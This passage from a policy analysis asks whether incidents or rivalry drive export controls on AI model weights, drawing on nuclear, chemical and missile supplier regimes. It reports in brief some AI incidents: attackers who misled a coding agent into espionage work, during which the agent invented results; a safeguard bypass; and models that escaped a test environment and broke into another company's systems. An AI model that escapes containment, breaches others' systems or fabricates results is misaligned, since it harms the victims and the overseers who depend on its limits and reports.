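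The evidence that states adopt controls in retaliation is clearer for other technologies than for AI. According to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, the trade scholar Cui Fan tied a round of Chinese controls in 2025 to an American expansion of export restrictions on 29 September that year. The AI draft of October 2026 did not follow a comparable American move. Commerce had lifted its order on Anthropic's models more than three months earlier, and Xi had just made a state visit to Washington. The draft also did not restrict the service that most foreign customers would miss.

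Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote that limits on Chinese models would mirror Washington's. The compute threshold does match the American one, but imitation explains little else. The draft adds tests for size and ranking that the American rule lacked, and it treats remote access the opposite way from the June letter. Beijing had also begun tightening before that letter: it ordered Meta to give up Manus in April, legal experts discussed barring the public release of the most sensitive models in May, and new rules on overseas deals appeared in early June. Washington did not imitate Beijing either, since it removed its own entry for weights a month after China proposed one.

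Chinese officials do not seem to have settled on a single purpose for the draft. It requires companies to register exports while the new entries are still in draft, and ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the Catalogue that did so. ChinaTalk thinks the ministry is collecting data so that it can decide later what to license. This would also explain why the draft can look like protection, security policy or a future bargaining tool, depending on the entry.

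### Why other governments have not followed

No government other than the United States appears to have put AI model weights on its control list or drafted an entry for them. Fear of misuse does not explain why other governments have not done so. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured in detail how well leading models can carry out cyberattacks, and a criminal could use a stolen British model as easily as an American one.

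The choke-point explanation is stronger, because only the United States and China make the leading models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its partners' dependence on trade into political power. A country that nearly monopolises an input can use export licences for the same purpose. France has no such power over models, because foreign customers would use American or Chinese ones if it restricted its own developers' weights.

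A government that controls a choke point still needs a reason to use it. The Netherlands already had one in ASML in 2022, yet Washington had to persuade the Dutch government to join the October controls. The Netherlands and Japan agreed in late January 2023, according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, though some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding". Belfield attributes chip-producing states' participation to shared concern about China's abilities and to alliance politics.

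Alliance politics would also explain the lack of allied controls on weights. Washington stopped enforcing its own control in May 2025, so it had little reason to press its allies to adopt one. A lack of legal power is a weaker explanation. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that allies often have no equivalent of the Entity List or of American rules on foreign-made products, but can generally control some chips and equipment outside the multilateral lists. Several European governments could probably add weights to their national lists.

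Even allies that adopt the same control list may apply it differently. Pryor's *Beyond Economics and Security* compared how the United States, Britain and Japan had handled sensitive exports to China since the late 1990s, and used research on bureaucratic politics and psychology to explain why like-minded governments resolved the same conflict between trade and security differently. If Britain and Japan both listed model weights, their officials might not refuse the same sales.

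Aggarwal and Reddie combine most of these explanations into five factors: market conditions, domestic politics, the nature of the technology, international regimes and the balance of power. Their framework is useful for comparing countries, but almost any decision fits at least one factor. The United States and China are also too few cases to separate the factors. They have the leading models and are each other's main rivals, so it is unclear from their behaviour whether controls come from the rivalry or from the choke point. A better test would be a country with a leading closed model and no comparable rival. If a French or South Korean developer reached the frontier and its government left the weights uncontrolled, rivalry would look like the more important cause.

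## Are incidents and crises decisive?

An incident here means a harm or near-harm involving a technology, and a crisis is an event that governments treat as needing an urgent response. Rivalry, bargaining or the protection of know-how can lead governments to control exports without either one. Many people still expect governments to restrict AI only after something goes wrong, and most of the groups that control sensitive exports do have an incident or crisis in their history.

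Someone who calls incidents decisive may mean any of four things:

- no control appears without an incident;
- a serious enough incident always brings a control;
- incidents settle when a control appears;
- incidents settle what a control covers.

Incidents are not necessary for controls if even one control was adopted without an incident prompting it, and they are not sufficient if even one grave incident led to no control. It is harder to judge whether an incident changed a control's timing or content, because that depends on what officials were already planning.

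### Policy windows and focusing events

In 1984 the American political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. The first is problems competing for attention, the second is solutions that experts have already worked out, and the third is politics, which covers who holds office, what interest groups want and how the public feels. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, usually briefly, and people who have a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. Kingdon called a disaster, crisis or powerful symbol that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event".

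His definition was loose enough to fit almost anything that came before a new law. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, prefer the narrower one that Thomas Birkland, one of their co-authors, proposed in 1997. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. Researchers can therefore identify an event without knowing whether a law followed, which makes the theory testable.

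Birkland's *After Disaster* studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found mixed effects on policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But many disasters never lead officials to consider new action, and DeLeo and colleagues report that windows for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem builds up, rather than after one-off events. School shootings in the United States regularly draw attention but seldom change the law. Even a new law may only add money to an existing programme, so its passage doesn't prove that policymakers learned from the event.

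DeLeo and colleagues also tested the idea on COVID-19, using mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record* since 1995. The pandemic had a profound effect on mentions in both, but it was neither sudden nor local, and experts had expected something like it. With diseases, officials more often react to indicators, such as a rising count of cases. AI probably resembles a pandemic more than an oil spill in this respect, because published tests show its abilities growing over time.

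Most of this evidence concerns domestic policy, where a legislature can respond to harm in its own country by passing a law. Export-control groups need several governments to agree, often about harm in another country, so their history is a better guide to whether an incident would lead to international controls on AI.

### Where the supplier groups came from

COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc, is the oldest of the modern arrangements. The table also lists four later groups and three other cases in which governments tightened existing rules or created new ones.

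| Arrangement | Earlier incident | Delay | What already existed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOM, 1949 | No single one; Berlin blockade from June 1948 | 17 months | American licensing of exports to the Soviet bloc | Common embargo lists |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1975 | India's nuclear test, May 1974 | 18 months to agreed guidelines | An American proposal for supplier talks; an older list of nuclear equipment | Guidelines without the inspection rule Washington wanted |
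| Australia Group, 1985 | UN finding that Iraq had used chemical weapons, early 1984 | Weeks to national controls, over a year to a first meeting | National licensing systems | Harmonised controls on chemicals |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, 1987 | No single one; rocket and missile tests, 1978–81 | About six years after the last of them | An American directive of 1982 | Common guidelines and list |
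| Tighter COCOM enforcement, 1987–88 | Toshiba-Kongsberg sales, public in 1987 | Months in Japan, over a year in the United States | A ban on the machines concerned | Heavier penalties |
| Nuclear dual-use list, 1992 | Discovery of Iraq's weapons programme, 1991 | About a year | Proposals from the 1970s | A new list and the inspection rule |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1995–96 | None; end of the Cold War | 21 months after COCOM closed | COCOM's lists and members | A wider, looser group |
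| UN Resolution 1540, April 2004 | Exposure of A. Q. Khan's network, winter 2003–04 | 12 weeks after Khan's confession | An American proposal of September 2003 | A duty on all states to control exports |

Of the eight cases, the Australia Group most strongly supports the view that incidents are decisive. According to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*, UN investigators reported that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and there was very clear evidence that Iraq had bought much of its material from the international chemical industry. Several governments began to license exports of the relevant chemicals in April 1984. Their rules differed and buyers tried to get round them, so in April 1985 Australia proposed a meeting to harmonise the rules. The Australia Group's *History* records that 15 countries and the European Commission met in Brussels that June. The incident largely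 determined when the controls began and what they covered, since they applied to the goods Iraq had been buying.

Egypt's use of poison gas in Yemen in the 1960s, however, had not led to a supplier group. The difference in 1984 was probably that governments learned their own companies had been supplying the country using the weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) also attributes its creation to a shock. Its *Why was the NSG created* explains that India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country could misuse nuclear technology it had received for peaceful purposes. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian reactor with American heavy water. But the idea of coordinating with other suppliers predated the test. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) includes an American committee paper dated 25 March 1974,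 almost eight weeks before the test, that proposed talks with them about the most sensitive technologies. The test led the United States to turn this proposal into a diplomatic campaign, which Kissinger, then secretary of state, approved in August.

India's 1974 nuclear test prompted the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it had less influence over what the members agreed. The obvious remedy was to supply only countries that let international inspectors into all their nuclear sites, a condition known as full-scope safeguards. France, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused, and Washington wanted France inside the group. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) uses newly released British files to show that the group therefore left out the condition, and also left out dual-use goods. The group stopped meeting after 1977.

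Those gaps soon mattered. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan was trying to buy inverters, which control the frequency of an electric current. Inverters have ordinary industrial uses, but they can also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1978 Britain decided to control their export and asked other manufacturing countries, one by one, to do the same. Pakistan had working centrifuges that year. The suppliers did not agree on a common list of dual-use goods until 1992.

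Pakistan's attempts to buy bomb-making equipment from members' factories were about as relevant to an export-control group as an incident could be, but they did not lead to a joint rule. Stewart's files give several reasons. France opposed further meetings, the Carter administration was more concerned about the other route to a bomb (extracting plutonium from spent fuel), and Britain did not want to give the Soviet Union, a fellow member, an opening in Pakistan. The public also knew little about the purchases, so the episode is a weak test of Birkland's theory. It is still good evidence that a serious incident is not enough to produce a joint rule, even when the officials in charge know all about it.

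The group met again in The Hague in March 1991, two months before UN inspectors first entered Iraq's nuclear sites, so the inspectors' findings could not have prompted the meeting, though the Gulf War and earlier suspicions could have. The dates therefore don't quite support Stewart's conclusion that the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme was the main reason the group met. The inspectors uncovered the scale of the programme in the months after they arrived, and their findings probably sped up the negotiations, which produced a dual-use list by April 1992. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, rejected the idea that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, though he gave the war much of the credit for early agreement.

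In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. This rule would not have stopped Iraq, which had already accepted such safeguards as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was a response to India's test eighteen years earlier, and it became possible because France had decided to join the treaty. As Kingdon's model predicts, advocates used the opening created by Iraq to pass a solution they had drafted for a different problem.

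### Regimes without a shock

The Missile Technology Control Regime grew out of concern over several events. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) lists South Korea's missile test in 1978, Iraq's attempt to buy old rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India's satellite launcher in 1980 and a German company's rocket test in Libya in 1981. The White House directive *Nuclear Capable Missile Technology Transfer Policy* (30 November 1982) replaced guidance from 1964. American officials then negotiated with the other six G7 members. *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Bowen, 1997) reports that it took about eighteen months to persuade them all that the rules had to cover space rockets, which use almost the same technology as ballistic missiles.

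The seven governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime on 16 April 1987, and no event that spring explains the date. The main threshold was a technical judgement. The strictest controls covered missiles that could carry 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, for 300 kilometres, roughly the distances in the smallest likely theatres of war. The foreword to *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995), a participant's account of the talks, credits "bottom up" work by government experts with support from more senior officials.

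Incidents did more for the missile regime after it was set up than before. In the winter of 1987–88, revelations that European companies were helping to build Argentina's Condor II rocket, which was also intended for Iraq and Egypt, exposed lax enforcement. Members discussed it at their first policy meeting in September 1988. Thirteen states joined between August 1990 and June 1993, a period that included Iraq's Scud attacks in the Gulf War.

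The theory that incidents drive controls fits COCOM and its successor loosely at best. The Berlin blockade and the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia increased tensions in 1948, but Washington had begun licensing exports to the Soviet bloc before the blockade started. COCOM closed in March 1994 because the Soviet threat had disappeared. The same change set the timing of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which COCOM's members and several former targets, including Russia, agreed on in December 1995.

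The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair caused a scandal but had a limited effect on export controls. In the early 1980s, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg, that could make quieter submarine propellers. When the sales became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Japan tightened its export law that year, and Congress penalised both companies in 1988. COCOM's rules already prohibited the sales, so governments added punishment and left the basic prohibition unchanged.

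The A. Q. Khan scandal probably helped the UN Security Council agree on Resolution 1540, but it could not have prompted the proposal. The resolution obliges every UN member to maintain effective export controls on items connected with weapons of mass destruction. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, after Khan, a Pakistani centrifuge engineer, confessed on television that February to selling nuclear technology abroad. But President Bush had proposed such a resolution to the UN in September 2003, before the scandal became public. American and British intelligence had been following Khan's network, so its activities may have influenced the proposal.

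### Incidents that produced no rule

A list of successful regimes makes incidents look more powerful than they are, because it leaves out the incidents that did not lead to a regime. *When have warning shots led to international*, an essay on past disasters, does better by including such incidents.

The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island led some 140,000 people to leave their homes. It changed American regulation and led to voluntary safety reviews abroad, but not to a treaty. Within five months of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, states adopted two binding conventions, one on warning other states of a nuclear accident and one on providing help after an accident. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The essay attributes the speed of the 1986 response to contamination that crossed borders,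 an undisputed source, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already had nuclear experts, treaty lawyers and the Soviet Union as a member.

The essay also gives ready solutions much of the credit for the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone. Scientists described the danger in 1974, but industry resisted regulation until the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, by which time the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes. The essay's cases were chosen partly because they are well known, and it presents its conditions as a rough guide. A weaker source, a research competition paper by James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem, supports this view. It examined 21 biosecurity events and found that governments usually recognised the warning but rarely turned it into binding rules.

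Export controls on AI only partly meet these conditions. The United States could reuse the text of entry 4E091, its repealed control on closed model weights. But the obvious international forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus, so Russia, which is a member, could block a new control. The source of an AI-related harm is also often disputed, unlike the source of radioactive fallout from a burning reactor.

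### What followed the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the operators told the model it was doing defensive testing and had it do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding flaws, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also invented some results, which its operators had to check by hand.

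The next major American decision on AI exports after the spying incident, in January 2026, made it easier to sell advanced chips to China, even though an incident with a foreign state, sensitive targets and a named American model seemed ideal for prompting a transfer control. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act that month, but it had passed an earlier version in September 2024, before the incident. A licence requirement for weights would not have stopped the spies, who used the service through accounts and lied about their purpose.

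The reported bypass of June 2026 is the best AI example of an incident determining when a control was imposed. According to Mondaq, an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, which exposed the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. The Commerce Department's letter arrived three days after the models' release. Nobody reported an attack that used the method, so the incident was at most a near miss.

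Even in this case, other causes are hard to rule out. Anthropic had already reported that a preview of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser, and Woodward and Rogoyski connect the letter to that ability. The bypass may have prompted a step that officials were already inclined to take. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its own new model at the government's request, though no bypass had been reported. The incident also does not explain the letter's choice of whom to restrict, since the bypass method would have worked for Americans too.

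In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the production systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for a test and believed it had isolated them. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and escaped the test environment. In August Meta reported that one of its models had hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press accounts of models "going rogue", because people had switched off the safeguards and failed to secure the test environment.

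These disclosures are hard to connect with any later transfer control. A licence requirement regulates who may receive a model, but these models escaped from their own developers' tests. China's draft rules appeared in October, but the ministry had started meeting companies about them in June. The American rule in November concerned Chinese companies' use of chips and deleted the control-list entry for weights. Euronews reported in the autumn that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and those questions are closer to what went wrong.

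The most recent case came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They withheld the methods, did not name the algorithms, and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause such research. It is too early to know whether an export control will follow. Control lists already cover some tools for breaking encryption, so the existing rules may apply to the unpublished methods. Because two companies made such discoveries separately, others with comparable models may be able to do the same, even if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models and methods in the United States.

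### Working backwards from the controls

A fairer test also starts with the controls and asks what preceded them.

| Control | Nearest earlier incident involving the technology | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, October 2022 | None involving AI | Restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei since 2019 |
| National controls on quantum computers, 2023–24 | None | Wassenaar talks from 2022 |
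| US entry for closed weights, January 2025 | Leak of Meta's LLaMA model, March 2023 | Consultation in 2018; executive order with the same threshold in 2023 |
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Reported bypass, days before | Voluntary testing scheme, signed on 2 June |
| China's draft Catalogue, October 2026 | OpenAI and Meta disclosures, July and August | Ministry meetings from June |
| US chip rule, November 2026 | Scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, November | Drafting by late August |

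The quantum controls are the clearest evidence that governments can adopt export controls without an incident. No quantum computer had harmed anyone, but officials in several countries adopted matching controls because they expected the machines to matter later. No AI disaster prompted the 2022 chip controls either.

In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody put them on the open internet. Meta responded by releasing the model's successor for general download that July. BIS did not introduce a control meant to prevent such leaks until January 2025, and it set the threshold at more than a hundred times the computation used to train LLaMA. BIS justified the control by what a future leak might do, and the approaching change of president better explains the timing.

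When incidents are frequent, almost any new rule will follow some of them by chance. The spying campaign, the bypass, the two hacking disclosures and the cryptographic findings were five incidents in about thirteen months. If such events arrived at random at that rate, the chance that a control introduced on any given date would follow at least one of them within three months would be 1 − e^(−3 × 5/13), or about 68 per cent. To show that an incident influenced a control, a researcher would need evidence from the decision process, such as a draft that changed after the event, or a comparison with a similar period in which no incident occurred.

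### Waiting for a warning shot

People who worry about catastrophic AI often speak of a "warning shot", an event that does limited harm but convinces governments of a larger danger. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks which events would persuade which decision makers, whether researchers could stage convincing demonstrations safely, and how to keep governments from settling for "shallow, local patches". The June episode ended with something like such a patch. Anthropic trained a filter against the reported method, and Commerce withdrew its order.

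*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, written in mid-2026, grades possible events by whether they are likely, early enough, visceral, sudden and unexpected, whether people would attribute them to AI, and whether they would turn opinion against further development. It adds that a response has to be available. Most candidates look weak by these standards. Investigators might never prove that AI had helped to cause a pandemic, and the public might want more AI in medicine afterwards. Cyberattacks may grow worse so gradually that no single one stands out. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, which caused fuel shortages in the American south-east, left a deeper impression than a 2015 attack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, because many more people felt the effects.

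The essay judges incidents by whether they turn the public against AI, which suits its aim of halting development of the most advanced systems. But export controls can also follow an event that makes a government want AI more. If a rival's army won a battle with AI-written drone software, Washington or Beijing might spend more on AI at home and forbid its sale abroad. An event that safety researchers regard as a warning about the technology itself could therefore lead to restrictions on foreigners alone and leave development untouched.

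*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* argues that a disaster serves as a warning only if people already understand what such an event would mean. A passage on the same page calls "warning shot" a "viciously circular" term, since it means whatever event convinces the person using it. Birkland's definition avoids this circularity by describing the event before its effects. It does not answer the essay's other objection, that hoping for a disaster is callous.

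*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) adds that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI while they wait, because hardware spreads, training methods improve, and somebody may release a catastrophically dangerous model. It recommends cheap measures now that would keep stronger ones possible. If the first serious incident involves an open model, thousands of people will already have its weights, and a licence can affect only later models.

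For closed models, the American government has less need to prepare. Mayer Brown points out in an analysis on Mondaq that BIS could add a technical description of worrying models to 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Every developer would then face the same published threshold, whereas the June letter was an order to one company. The government has no comparable tool for published weights.
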